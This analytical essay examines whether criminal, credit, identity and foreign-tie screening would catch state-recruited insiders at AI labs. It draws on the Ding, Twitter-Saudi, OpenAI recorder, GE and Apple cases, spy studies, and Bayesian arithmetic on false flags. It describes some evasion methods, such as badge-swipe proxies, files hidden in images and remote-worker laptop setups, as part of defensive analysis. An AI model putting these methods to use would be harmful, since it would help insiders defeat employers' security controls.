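An extra recheck in 2023, in the middle of the scheme, would probably have found nothing. Ding was not arrested until 2024, so neither a new fingerprint check nor an automatic alert service such as the FBI's Rap Back would have reported anything before then. A salary from Rongshu would not have appeared on an American credit report, and the nuclear update does not include a question about second jobs. A search of Chinese company registers might have turned up Zhisuan, which Ding formally incorporated in October 2023, but neither industry requires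 such a search, and Google would have had less than three months to run one before it found him out anyway.

The parts of the nuclear model that might have caught Ding are those that don't rely on records. A supervisor doing an annual review should have wondered about his five months in China, unless he had approved leave or had said he was working from there. Before travelling to China in late 2023, Ding also gave his badge to an intern and asked her to swipe it from time to time so that he would seem to be in the office. She testified that he had not told her he was raising money for a start-up, and that it was not uncommon for people to swipe in for one another after Google told staff to return to the office. A nuclear worker trained to report odd behaviour might have reported the request. But the intern, like colleagues at the plants where Sharif Mobley worked, did not report what she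 saw because it did not seem important.

The brokers' habit of reviewing staff correspondence would have caught little, since Ding's known dealings with Li and Yuan ran mostly through WeChat.

### The signs that did exist

The table lists the main signs from the Department of Justice's indictment and The Wire China's reporting. The last column shows who could have seen each sign at the time, whether or not they understood it.

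| Sign | When | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Job-hunting in China | From August 2020 | The recruiter and the companies he approached |
| Uploads to personal accounts | May 2022 to spring 2023; December 2023 | Google, in its network logs |
| Senior post at Rongshu | June 2022 to April 2023 | Rongshu, and the investors it approached |
| Five months in China | October 2022 to March 2023 | Airlines and border authorities; possibly Google, from his logins |
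| Raising money for Zhisuan | Autumn 2023, in public from late November | Investors, then anyone who read MiraclePlus's write-up of the event |
| Application to a talent programme | December 2023 | The programme's officials in Shanghai |
| Badge swipes while he was away | December 2023 | The intern; Google, from its cameras and logs |
| One-way ticket to Beijing | Booked on 14 December 2023 | The airline |

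None of these would appear in a criminal or credit file. Google already had the evidence for at least two of them but failed to put it together.

Google came close to catching Ding in early December 2023. Security staff noticed that he had uploaded 66 more files, some with information about other employees, and suspected that he was about to change jobs and poach colleagues. Investigator Bradley Fuller called him by video on 8 December at nine in the morning California time. Ding was sitting in a dark room in China, where it was one in the morning. He said he had no other job and was not looking for one. He then signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential files, and Fuller closed the case. Someone swiped Ding's badge at his California office that same day, while he was in China.

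Google had an alert for this situation, in which a person's badge and login appear in different places, and a policy of restricting network access for staff who travelled to China. The Wire China reported that the company nonetheless failed to flag the mismatch. A member of the security team testified that Ding's way of copying the files he uploaded earlier had made them hard for Google's software to recognise. That software also has to track about six million uploads and downloads a day. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former Defense Intelligence Agency official who follows Chinese economic espionage, called Google's work on insider threats "horrific". That seems harsh as a judgment of the missed uploads, but about right for the December interview, because Google was already looking at Ding by then and could have checked where he was.

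Google learned of Ding's pitch in Beijing from someone outside the company, who has never been publicly identified. The tip arrived on the night of 28 December 2023, more than a month after MiraclePlus had published Ding's biography and a summary of his business. About an hour later Google cut off his network access, then searched his past activity and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. Google referred the case to the FBI on 5 January 2024, and agents broke down his door the next morning, a day before he was due to fly to Beijing. The agents had to rush to get a search warrant, which suggests that the government had not been watching him either.

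### A recruit or a founder?

None of the public evidence shows that a foreign state recruited Ding. He found Rongshu through a commercial recruiter after six other introductions had failed, and an intelligence service would be unlikely to turn away a Google chip engineer for lacking the right experience. He then quit the job he had been offered to start his own firm. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the August ruling, in which Chhabria wrote that there was no indication that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government. In his view, by late 2023 Ding merely wanted to "make money off the Chinese government". Prosecutors had Ding's messages and devices, and they had every reason to present evidence of a handler if they knew of one. They may hold intelligence that they would not reveal in court, but nothing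 in the case suggests that they do.

The prosecution's better argument is that China did not need to recruit him. Engineers abroad could read in its published policies which technologies it wanted, and state-owned investors and talent programmes were ready to reward anyone who brought them home. Ding's slides for investors cited a 2017 plan by China's cabinet to develop AI. This is close to the "whole of society" approach that INSA describes, and losing chip designs this way harms a company as much as losing them to a spy.

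Ding's case is good evidence that record-based screening cannot catch someone who decides to steal three years after being hired. But it doesn't support the claim that states choose insiders because their records are clean, since no government appears to have chosen him. A successful appeal by the Justice Department would not change that. It would restore a finding that Ding meant to benefit Chinese state bodies, which he could have done without anyone in Beijing asking him to.

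## What do other spying cases at technology companies show?

Ding seems to have had no recruiter. About seven years before Ding began copying files, an aide to a Saudi prince cultivated two employees already working at Twitter, and a jury later found that one of them had acted as a Saudi agent. Nobody has pointed to anything in either man's records that would have deterred an employer from hiring him. Prosecutors have also raised the possibility of a Saudi connection at OpenAI, though they have not charged one. An engineer at General Electric and another at Apple also took confidential files, but neither man is known to have had a handler.

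### Twitter and Saudi Arabia

Twitter hired Ahmad Abouammo, a US citizen, in November 2013 to persuade prominent people in the Middle East to use the site. Half of its users in the region were in Saudi Arabia, so getting to know important Saudis was part of his job. In June 2014 he arranged an office tour for Saudi entrepreneurs, where he met Bader Binasaker, a close aide to Mohammed bin Salman, now the crown prince.

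The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, described what happened next in its ruling, *United States v. Abouammo* (2024). Binasaker first asked for a routine favour, a blue tick to show that the prince's account was genuine. In December 2014 he met Abouammo in London and gave him a Hublot watch, which Abouammo later tried to sell for $42,000. They also discussed Mujtahidd, an anonymous account that accused the royal family of corruption. Soon afterwards Abouammo began looking up the account's private details, including its owner's email address and phone number. Binasaker wired him $100,000 in February 2015, and the same amount twice more after Abouammo left Twitter that May.

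Abouammo could look up only the occasional user. BuzzFeed News reported that in February 2015 he put the Saudis in touch with Ali Alzabarah, a colleague who could do much more. Alzabarah was a site reliability engineer, a job that requires very wide access to keep a website running. He was a Saudi citizen who had come to the United States in 2005 on a Saudi scholarship, earned computer science degrees and joined Twitter in August 2013. The FBI's complaint says he began pulling user data in May 2015 and within six months had taken data on more than 6,000 users.

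The Saudis therefore reached the engineer through someone whose job was to be friendly to foreign dignitaries. AI labs also have staff who deal with foreign governments and customers. These staff may not have access to model weights themselves, but they know which of their colleagues do.

Alzabarah's reward was less tangible than Abouammo's. In a July 2015 note that the FBI recovered from his Apple account, he wrote that he wanted a permanent position at a charity run by a Saudi official, to secure his family's future. He later became chief executive of an arm of the crown prince's foundation.

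Western intelligence officials helped Twitter discover Alzabarah by warning its executives in late 2015 that the Saudis were grooming him, according to a New York Times article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Saudis’ Image Makers*. On 2 December, managers confronted him about the user accounts he had accessed, took his laptop and escorted him out of the building. He called a handler that evening and left for Saudi Arabia the next morning with his wife and daughter. He emailed his resignation on the way, according to the Justice Department's *Two Former Twitter Employees and a Saudi National Charged*.

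Engadget (2018) reported that Twitter's own investigation found no evidence that he had given data to the Saudis. The FBI later alleged that he had. Both conclusions could be reasonable given the evidence Twitter and the FBI each had, because a company's logs show which accounts an employee opened but not what the employee then told someone in person or over an encrypted app.

The same difficulty arose at Abouammo's trial. Investigators never recovered his WhatsApp messages with Binasaker, and the trial judge said there was a good deal of circumstantial evidence, but no direct evidence, that he had passed on what he looked up. In August 2022 the jury convicted him on six of 11 counts, including acting as an unregistered agent of a foreign government.

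That count is a better test of the objection than economic espionage, which doesn't require orders from a government. The law defines an agent as someone who agrees to operate in the United States under the direction or control of a foreign government or official. Abouammo's lawyers argued that Binasaker was not an official. The appeals court said it didn't need to decide this, because the evidence allowed the jury to find that he had acted at the behest of the Saudi government.

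His conviction as an agent still stands, but on 11 June 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned his conviction for falsifying a document. When FBI agents visited his Seattle home in October 2018, he told them the Saudi money was for consulting and went upstairs to fetch an invoice. The file's metadata showed that he had created it while they waited. The justices overturned the conviction because prosecutors had tried him in California for something he did in Washington state. The Star-Telegram's *US Supreme Court overturns ex-Twitter employee's obstruction conviction in Saudi spy case* noted that the ruling did not affect the other counts. The case then went back to the appeals court, which had already upheld the other five convictions but thrown out his 42-month sentence. He had left prison in June 2025.

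A criminal check in 2013 would presumably have cleared the Twitter employee, since his lawyers cited his lack of other convictions when they asked for leniency, according to Dawn. A foreign-influence check would not have found his link to Binasaker either, because the two men had not yet met. Twitter's rules required him to report the gifts he later received, and his lawyer conceded that he broke those rules by not disclosing $100,000 and a watch. Al-Monitor (2022) reported that she called the gift "pocket change" by the standards of Saudi generosity. Such a rule gives an employer grounds to dismiss someone, but it helps uncover gifts only when the employee is honest or careless.

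Nor had Twitter prepared its staff. A former colleague of Abouammo told BuzzFeed News that nobody had warned them that anyone might approach them.

### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer, joined OpenAI in July 2025. His LinkedIn profile listed an earlier job at Meta, according to *OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect ‘came to the US with a dream’* (Combs, 2026). He had been a legal US resident since September 2020. Neither the charges nor the reporting mentions a conviction, a bad debt or trouble at Meta.

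On 30 September 2026 OpenAI staff found a small recorder, wrapped in toilet paper, plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The Justice Department's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) says OpenAI dated the recorder's installation to about 28 September. Executives used the room for leadership meetings and briefings with government officials, and Alfozan was not authorized to use it.

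The evidence against him comes mostly from cameras and logs, according to *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026), which draws on the FBI's affidavit. About six weeks before he allegedly built the device, he asked an AI assistant inside OpenAI which meeting rooms hosted important meetings and where outside partners usually met. In September, cameras recorded him near the conference room on ten different days. By 5 October, the room itself had a hidden camera, which filmed him checking behind the television. The same day, he left a bag in a printer room, where security staff found a second recording board next to his wallet and ID. The FBI arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI fired him.

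It is not known whether the device recorded anything. OpenAI copied its memory card but couldn't recover or decrypt the files. The company says it has no sign that he improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data.

OpenAI handled its suspect, Alfozan, more cautiously than Twitter had handled Alzabarah. It seems to have worked with the FBI for several days without letting Alfozan know, and agents reached him three days before a one-way flight to Saudi Arabia. Twitter had accused Alzabarah in person, and he was gone by the next morning.

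Prosecutors described Alfozan's Saudi ties in a memo asking the court to keep him in custody. ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026) reports that he was in frequent WhatsApp contact with a member of the Saudi royal family throughout 2025 and 2026, most recently on 5 October. The royal wanted him to join an AI initiative in Saudi Arabia and told him in May that "Saudi needs you more". Asked when he would leave OpenAI, Alfozan allegedly said he would wait until his stock vested. Investigators also found a note headed "Riyadh tasks", which listed errands such as finding an apartment, a job for his wife and a Saudi passport for his son.

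All of this could fit an engineer who was planning to go home. A recruiter's interest in him and a listening device in a conference room are suspicious, but prosecutors have not released any message in which the royal, or anyone else in Saudi Arabia, asked him to record anything.

Prosecutors have stressed that his wife and infant son left the country after his arrest, and say that the Saudi government paid for their original tickets. When the airline cancelled that flight, a Saudi military official booked them another in business class. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026) says they were going to Saudi Arabia, while 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese news report based on the Wall Street Journal, says the second flight was to Qatar. The Chinese report also says his lawyer told the court that the official was the wife's brother-in-law, and that she had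 left because of a visa problem and planned to return.

The defence has answered some of the other points. The engineer's lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character" and said that the ticket to Saudi Arabia was "prepaid" (Forlini, 2026, *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'*). The engineer was due to start parental leave, which would explain the timing of the trip, though perhaps not the lack of a return date.

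On 6 November Alfozan pleaded not guilty to the only charge against him, intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. No espionage charge has become public since. Prosecutors said in October that more serious charges might follow, and that his conduct was a crime whether he meant to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government "or both" (Al-Monitor, *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*, 2026). A judge initially refused him bail as a flight risk, but he was out on bond by 25 November (Combs, *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*, 2026).

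If the allegations are true, the nuclear industry's checks would still have had little information to examine in July 2025. His American credit history, for example, may have been short. A question about foreign contacts might have revealed more, since the messages with the royal went on "throughout 2025" and some may predate his job. But an honest answer would have been that he knew a member of a very large ruling family who wanted him to work in Saudi Arabia, and plenty of Saudi engineers with good American jobs could probably say something similar.

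He worked on the product team, and using the device took only a few minutes alone with a television. A lab that followed Just Security's advice to look hardest at the few people who can move raw weights might not have examined him closely.

### Engineers at General Electric and Apple

Xiaoqing Zheng, a US citizen born in China, joined GE's power business in Schenectady, New York, in 2008, where he worked on turbine seals. GE's security staff first questioned him in 2014, after he copied more than 19,000 files to an external drive. He said he had deleted the files, and he kept his job. Ding also kept his job at Google for a few weeks after signing a similar statement. GE was monitoring Zheng's computer by July 2018, when the FBI said he hid turbine files inside a picture of a sunset and emailed it to himself.

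GE reportedly also knew that Zheng had a business in China. His indictment alleged that the Chinese government supported his companies there, and that he and a partner dealt with officials to arrange research agreements with state institutions. A jury convicted him in 2022 of conspiracy to commit economic espionage, according to the Justice Department, and a judge sentenced him to two years in prison. The verdict doesn't show that an intelligence officer selected him, and he had worked at GE for years before the conduct described in the indictment.

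No one has alleged that a government was involved in Xiaolang Zhang's case at Apple. He joined the company's self-driving car project in December 2015. In spring 2018 he took paternity leave and went to China. When he returned, he resigned, saying he wanted to be near his sick mother, then mentioned that he would be working for XMotors, a Chinese electric car start-up. His manager thought he was being evasive and called in Apple's security staff, who found a surge in his downloads and footage of him carrying hardware out of the building while he was on leave. FBI agents arrested him at San Jose airport that July as he was about to fly to China. He pleaded guilty to trade secret theft in 2022 and was sentenced to 120 days.

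Zhang is closer to an ordinary thief than to a spy, but a background check would probably have treated him and Abouammo alike.

### The five cases side by side

In the table, "none known" means that no public account mentions a conviction or serious financial trouble from before the person was hired. Employers do not publish their hiring files, so this does not prove that the person's record was clean.

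| Employee | Record at hiring | Foreign ties visible at hiring | First known approach | Reward, and where it showed | How the case came to light | State's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abouammo, Twitter | None known; his lawyers cited no other convictions | None to Saudi Arabia on the public record | After hiring | Watch and $300,000; first wire went to a Lebanese account in his father's name | FBI investigation of leaks at Twitter | Proved at trial |
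| Alzabarah, Twitter | None known | Saudi citizen with a Saudi scholarship | After hiring | A job in Saudi Arabia, visible only once he took it | Tip from Western intelligence, then questions about his account access | Alleged; he has not stood trial |
| Alfozan, OpenAI | None known | Saudi citizen | Job offers in 2025 and 2026; possible contact before hiring | Alleged job offer, in his WhatsApp messages | Staff found the device | Suggested by prosecutors, not charged |
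| Zheng, GE | None known | Born in China | No recruiter identified | Alleged state support for his companies, in China | GE's computer monitoring | Intent or knowledge that China would benefit, proved; recruitment not shown |
| Zhang, Apple | None known | Family in China | Job with a start-up, after hiring | The job itself, which he told Apple about | His manager's suspicion, then logs and cameras | None alleged |

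Repeating the checks would have added very little. Alfozan had been in his job for about 15 months when the FBI arrested him, and Abouammo left Twitter after about 18 months. Alzabarah and Zhang each stayed less than two and a half years. None of the four would have reached a first recheck, even on the nuclear industry's three-year cycle for critical jobs. Zheng worked at GE for a decade and would have been rechecked several times, but there is no sign that a new credit report or criminal search would have found anything before his arrest.

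Abouammo is the only one of the five whose alleged reward included large, documented sums from a foreign official. Even so, an employer could not easily have traced the money. It went into a Lebanese account that he had recently opened in his father's name. He withdrew $15,000 on a visit and moved some of the rest to his American bank, and BuzzFeed News reported that part of the money was used as the down payment on a house in Seattle. A gift that lets someone borrow less can even improve their credit report. The bank could have seen the transfer, and a mortgage lender might have asked where the deposit came from, but neither reports to the customer's employer.

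The prospect of a better job appears in more of these cases than cash does. Alzabarah hoped for a secure post at a charity, Alfozan allegedly discussed a national AI project, and Zhang had an offer from a car company. This should worry AI labs in particular, because their staff already earn a great deal, and a foreign government may find it easier to offer one of them a laboratory to run than enough money to tempt them. Competitors also tempt the labs' honest employees with better jobs all the time.

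Four of the five had foreign ties, the most visible item at hiring, but these varied so much that it is hard to see what rule an employer could have drawn from them. A ban on Saudi citizens would have kept out Alzabarah and Alfozan but let in Abouammo, who started the affair at Twitter. Citizenship was no better a guide outside the technology industry. The Justice Department's *Former FAA Contractor Sentenced for Illegally Acting as an Agent* describes Abouzar Rahmati, a naturalised American and contractor for the federal aviation regulator who admitted in 2025 to acting as an agent of Iran.

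These people were exposed mostly by their conduct at work. GE monitored a computer, a manager at Apple distrusted an explanation, and someone at OpenAI looked behind a television. Twitter's logs held months of evidence of what Alzabarah was opening, but its executives first learned of a possible plot from intelligence officials. Twitter's is the only one of the five cases in which outside intelligence clearly supplied the first warning, and one of two in which prosecutors alleged a real foreign handler.

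### Who is missing from the court files

One good counterexample is enough to refute the claim that an employee with a clean record is safe, and Abouammo's case is probably one. These prosecutions cannot show how many recruited insiders there are, because a case reaches court only after somebody has noticed an insider, gathered evidence and decided to prosecute.

Suppose prosecutors charged ten recruited insiders at technology companies in a year. If investigators catch half of all such people, there were 20 of them. If they catch one in a hundred, there were 1,000. The court files would look the same in both situations, and nobody outside government has a good way to choose between them. (People inside government may not have one either.)

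Insiders who get caught are also likely to be less careful than those who don't. Abouammo forged an invoice while two FBI agents sat downstairs, and Alfozan allegedly left a spare recorder in a bag with his ID. Prosecuted cases may therefore understate how often recruited insiders have clean records.

Court cases can also make background checks look less effective than they are. Large technology companies generally screen the people they hire, so most insiders there have already passed some check. Suppose a foreign service sends ten applicants to an AI lab. The lab rejects four because they have a conviction or an invented degree, and it hires the other six. The FBI eventually arrests three of the six, all of whom have clean records. Someone who read only the indictments would conclude that screening had achieved nothing, although it had turned away four of the ten. The rejected applicants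 would appear in no court file, and the lab might never learn who had sent them.

Five cases with no known record at hiring are therefore weaker evidence about the value of screening than they seem. We would expect to see such cases if the checks were useless, but also if they worked well on the people they can catch. The timing of the approaches is better evidence, since no hiring check in 2013, however strict, could have found Binasaker's watch, which came later.

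Employers and governments also keep some cases quiet. After Alzabarah fled, Twitter's general counsel told a fellow executive that the men were out of the company and that "you can never talk about it", BuzzFeed News reported. The public learned of the affair almost three years later from the New York Times article, and the first charges came a year after that. A case may never reach court because the company lets the suspect resign, which avoids embarrassment and perhaps a lawsuit, or because an intelligence agency prefers to protect its source.

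The pattern of nationalities deserves particular caution because American prosecutors decide which cases appear. One of Abouammo's former colleagues told BuzzFeed News that American, British and Israeli agencies had also pressed Twitter's media staff for users' private information, and that he had refused many times. Nobody knows how many of his colleagues agreed. An employee who helped a friendly government would be much less likely to be indicted than one who helped China or Iran, and investigators who expect spies to come from certain countries will examine more people from them. The foreign ties in the table may therefore partly reflect where the FBI was looking. An AI lab can't use them to estimate how much more likely an engineer born in Riyadh or Beijing is to spy than one born in Ohio.

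## How often do criminal, credit and identity records expose a state agent?

No study of known spies appears to report what share had a conviction, a serious debt or a false identity on file the day they started work. Researchers have instead collected cases and noted how people behaved at any time before their arrest. By that looser measure, between a quarter and a third of known American spies had money trouble, and about three in ten had done something criminal.

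### The spies researchers have counted

The Pentagon's Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC) has the largest collection of espionage cases. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) uses it to study 209 American citizens who spied or tried to. Most passed government secrets to a foreign state, but the study also includes people who leaked to the press or broke export laws. Herbig relied mainly on public sources, so a debt that no journalist or prosecutor wrote about is missing from her counts.

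Two years later the same office published a narrower study, *The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019). It examined 83 people who had taken material from the Defense Department, all arrested after November 1985 and convicted by the end of 2017. Two researchers coded each case separately, then compared the person's conduct before arrest with the government's 13 guidelines for granting security clearances. Many of the same spies are in both studies, so agreement between the studies is weaker evidence than it seems.

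The best source on theft from companies is CERT, a computer security centre at Carnegie Mellon University. *Spotlight On* (Collins, Spooner and colleagues, 2013) covers 29 of the more than 700 cases in CERT's database. In each, insiders used computers to steal commercial secrets from an American organisation to benefit one abroad.

None of these groups closely matches the staff of an AI lab. More than half of the 83 people in the Defense Department cases were serving in the military when they began, and 29 were in their twenties. Herbig's sample contains only US citizens, three-quarters of them born in the country, so it would exclude Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, and Ali Alzabarah, the Saudi engineer at Twitter. The CERT cases come closest by profession, since more than 70 percent of those insiders were scientists or engineers. But they stole for a foreign organisation or a company they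 had founded abroad, and a state was not necessarily involved.

CPNI, then the British government's adviser on protecting infrastructure, also collected insider cases. Its *Insider Misuse of IT Systems* sorts them by what the person did, such as fraud, sabotage or helping outsiders hack into a network. These categories help with designing computer controls, but not with deciding whom to hire.

| | Herbig | Jaros and colleagues | Collins and colleagues |
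|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 209 Americans who began spying in 1947–2015 | 83 people convicted after taking Defense Department material | 29 thefts from US organisations for foreign beneficiaries |
| Crime | Not among the personal attributes tabulated | 25 (30%) showed criminal conduct before arrest | No figure |
| Money trouble | 68 (33%) had trouble with debt shortly before spying | 21 (25%) matched the guideline on finances | No figure |
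| Foreign ties | 39 of the 67 who began since 1990 (58%) had foreign business contacts or acquaintances | 44 (53%) had foreign relatives, associates or friends, not counting handlers | 22 (76%) helped an organisation in their country of birth |
| How it began | 120 volunteered, 87 were recruits | 47 volunteered, 24 were recruits; some fit neither group | Insider made contact in 11, foreign organisation in 6, unclear in 12 |

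### Convictions, clearances and foreign ties

The figure for crime is the least reliable in the table. It counts any criminal conduct up to the day of arrest, including offences committed long after hiring and offences that may never have led to a conviction an employer could find. On the other hand, public sources will have missed some offences. Most known spies would probably have passed a criminal check when they were hired, but nobody can say how large that majority is.

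Security clearances offer better evidence. By Herbig's count, 138 of the 209 held one when they began to spy, so about two-thirds had already passed a government investigation. Another 21 had no clearance but worked with an accomplice who had access to classified information. Many of the 138 were presumably honest when they were investigated, so the figure doesn't show that investigators overlooked something. It also doesn't show how many would-be spies failed the investigation and never got access to secrets.

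Foreign ties are more common among these spies than crime or debt. The share with such ties rose from 18 percent among those who began spying before 1980 to 58 percent in the latest group. A foreign-influence check would therefore have had something to examine in more of these cases than a criminal or credit check. But at an AI lab, it would also have something to examine for most honest researchers.

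Concealing a foreign tie may be a stronger warning sign than having one. Jaros and colleagues found that 42 of the 83 people they studied had failed to report a foreign contact when the rules required it, including cases where the contact was the person's handler. An employer can use this sign only if it requires staff to report foreign contacts and has some other way of learning about them.

### Few spies take the job in order to spy

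Nine of the 83 sought out a particular job or career intending to take material, and there was no evidence that the other 74 had such a plan. If that is typical, a hiring check can usually find, at most, a weakness that might matter later.

The exceptions can do great damage. Ana Montes, who trained with Cuban intelligence in 1985, reported to Havana for 17 years and became the Defense Intelligence Agency's top Cuba specialist. According to Herbig, she and the friend who recruited her flew to Madrid, then traveled through Prague to Cuba on false passports supplied by Cuban agents. Her own passport could have shown nothing more suspicious than a trip to Spain.

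These studies are also relevant to the claim that states choose people with clean records. Foreign intelligence services recruited 57 of Herbig's spies, a little over a quarter. Friends or relatives brought in another 30, and the rest volunteered, so in most known cases no intelligence officer selected the person. Carnegie Mellon University's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2017) covers a broader group and reports that outsiders had recruited or induced only 14 percent of the malicious insiders in its database. Many of those outsiders were probably fraudsters rather than governments.

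But volunteers are easier to catch. Many of the volunteers Herbig studied began by contacting a foreign embassy, even though the press had widely reported that the FBI watches the entrances of the embassies they were likely to choose. In the Defense Department study, 28 of the 83 people studied dealt with an undercover agent or informant. An intelligence service that spends two years befriending an engineer gives investigators much less to notice, so recruits probably make up a larger share of all spies than of known spies.

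For 20 of the 83, a setback at work, such as a demotion, a revoked clearance or a refused request for leave, contributed to the decision to spy. The employer already has this information and doesn't need an outside agency to supply it.

Coercion seems to have been rare. Herbig judged it the main motive for five people who began spying before 1980 and for nobody who began later. Defendants have a strong reason to say they were coerced, so the low number probably isn't due to underreporting after arrest. It may still be a poor guide for AI labs, which employ many more people with parents or siblings living under the recruiting government.

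### The case for checking finances

Credit files are probably the ordinary records most likely to identify a future spy, if any can. Money was the only or main motive for 102 of the 209 spies Herbig studied, and an immediate financial crisis seems to have triggered the espionage for 16 of them. Espionage offers fast cash to people who see no other way out, and credit reports are designed to show who is in financial trouble.

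The standard example is Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who said he started selling secrets to Moscow because he needed $50,000 to pay off his debts. An employer that knew about those debts could have moved him to less sensitive work or helped him with a loan, and either would have been a small burden compared with the damage his spying caused.

The Taiwanese report mentioned earlier strengthens the case, because recruiters there reportedly look for people with bad finances. Martin and Heijmans write that the operatives want introductions to the soldiers' colleagues as well as secrets. A foreign service can therefore use one person in debt to reach others with good credit. If Chinese intelligence works this way, the objection is based on the reverse of the recruiters' preferences, at least for soldiers.

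Neither PERSEREC study compares spies with honest colleagues in the same jobs. Young service members often have debts, so the share of spies who had trouble with debt, about a third, might be well above the normal rate or close to it. The findings of Jaros and colleagues are also less encouraging for credit checks than Herbig's figures. Money motivated 40 of the 83 people they studied, but few of those 40 showed signs of financial pressure, and the researchers attributed the motive to greed.

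The other difficulty is timing, because Herbig's figure for debt covers roughly the six months before the person began to spy. Half of those who began since 1990 were 40 or older, and many must have been in their jobs for years by then. A check at hiring, or one every five years, could easily miss a debt that built up within a few months. Continuous vetting of credit records would suit this pattern much better.

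### What a credit report leaves out

A credit report does not list income, so it would not have shown the more than $1 million that Ames eventually made from spying for Moscow. Once the payments began, he could clear his debts, and a new report might have made his finances look under control. He bought a house with cash, so there was no mortgage to record.

Unexplained wealth is still a real sign of spying. Herbig found reports of it in 44 of the 209 cases. In 41 of those, other people had noticed the spy spending beyond their means, on things colleagues and neighbours could see, such as cars and restaurant meals.

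Handlers can also keep the money out of the spy's own accounts, as the Saudis did by paying Ahmad Abouammo through an account in his father's name. Collins and colleagues describe a senior research engineer who was invited to lecture in his country of birth. A company there then hired him as a consultant and, over at least five years, sent his relatives more than $150,000 in return for his employer's secrets. His employer found out only when it interviewed someone who had worked for that company.

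In Herbig's latest group, 34 of the 50 people whose payments are known received nothing. This figure overstates how many were indifferent to money, since about half of the unpaid spies across all three periods were caught before they could collect. But another quarter acted out of ideology or loyalty to another country and did not ask for payment.

All of these problems are worse at an AI lab. A junior sailor's expensive new car will attract attention, but a researcher may have bought one by selling shares. Constantin reports that Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026, which will have given some of its staff an innocent explanation for sudden wealth. Well-paid researchers are also unlikely to show the financial distress that a credit check looks for, although some highly paid people do gamble or borrow too much.

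A spy may also want money as a sign of success. Ames later said he had wanted it because of "what it said about me", which was that he was not a failure. In 13 of the Defense Department's 83 cases, the person hoped to improve their career. A researcher who feels passed over could have the same motive and still have an excellent credit score.

Credit checks make more sense for a lab's lower-paid workers. Guards, cleaners and data centre technicians may have physical access to sensitive equipment, and their finances are more like those of the soldiers in Taiwan than those of the lab's researchers.

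### Applicants under false identities

Someone who applies under a false name poses a different problem, because they are already lying when the employer runs the check. The best-known examples are North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs at Western companies and send much of their pay to their government. SpyCloud, which sells security products, cites these schemes in its *Insider Threat Pulse Report* (2025) as a reason for employers to rethink their defences.

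An invented identity is fairly easy to expose because it has no credit history, school records or former colleagues behind it. A stolen identity is much harder to expose because the checks turn up a real American's clean record.

A borrowed identity is even harder to detect, because its owner takes part in the scheme. The owner can show a genuine driving licence, give fingerprints and even take a drug test, then let somebody overseas do the work. The employer sends a laptop to an American address, where an accomplice keeps it switched on. The worker controls it from abroad and so appears to be logging in from the United States.

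The controls that work against this check that the applicant is the person named in the documents, and that the same person then does the job. An employer can meet the applicant in person and compare their face with a photograph held by the authority that issued the document. It can also find a former manager's number independently and ask whether they recognise the applicant's picture. Handing over the laptop in person, and checking it later for remote-control software, makes it harder for an accomplice to stand in. Someone who willingly lets another person use their identity can pass any one of these checks, so the employer needs to repeat some of them after the person has started work.

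Fingerprints are useful even when the FBI has no match on file. If the employer can later confirm that the person at the keyboard is the one who gave the prints, a substitute cannot easily take over the job. Working in an office already provides much of this protection, since colleagues would notice if a different person turned up. The risk of substitution is greater with remote staff and outside contractors.

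Anthropic expects such applicants to keep targeting it, according to the filing quoted by Constantin. The statement doesn't identify who sent the earlier applicants, and some may have been ordinary fraudsters. It also can't show how often the checks fail, because a company can count only the impostors it has noticed.

Better identity checks would stop states from placing impostors but would not affect other ways of placing an agent. A state could still send someone under their own name, as China did with Glenn Shriver.

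## How many innocent employees would be flagged for each spy?

On the illustrative figures below, a records screen at an AI lab would flag about 300 innocent employees for each state-recruited insider it caught, and a broad screen for foreign ties would flag about 375. The ratios are this high because hardly any employees are spies, so nearly everyone screened is an innocent person who could be wrongly flagged. Acting on a specific tip from an intelligence service can flag far fewer innocent employees for each spy caught.

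### What a flag is worth

The value of a flag depends on three numbers. The base rate is the share of staff who work for a foreign state. The detection rate is the share of those agents the screen flags, and the false positive rate is the share of innocent staff it flags. A false positive can come from accurate records, because an employee who is not a spy may still have the debt or conviction that triggered the flag.

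Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, gives the rule that connects them, which is a form of Bayes' theorem:

odds after a flag = odds before it × (detection rate ÷ false positive rate)

The odds that an employee is an agent are the number of agents divided by the number of innocent employees. If one employee in 1,000 is an agent, the odds before any screening are 1 to 999. A screen that flags agents three times as often as it flags other people raises the odds for a flagged employee to 3 to 999, so that employee is still almost certainly innocent.

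If a screen flags only 3 percent of innocent people, a manager may wrongly conclude that anyone it flags is 97 percent likely to be guilty. Statisticians call this mistake the prosecutor's fallacy.

### A lab with 5,000 staff

Suppose an AI lab employs 5,000 people, five of whom are agents. The rates in this table are assumptions chosen to show the arithmetic, since nobody has measured them at a lab.

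| Screen | Share of agents flagged | Share of others flagged | Agents flagged | Innocents flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal, credit and other records | 10% | 3% | 0.5 | about 150 | 0.3% |
| Any significant foreign tie | 80% | 30% | 4 | about 1,500 | 0.3% |
| Specific intelligence lead | 30% | 0.05% | 1.5 | about 2.5 | 38% |

The figure of half an agent is an average, so at about six in ten labs like this one, the records screen would flag no agents. Even if it flagged 30 percent of agents, roughly the share of known spies with money trouble or criminal conduct, only 1 percent of the people it flagged would be agents.

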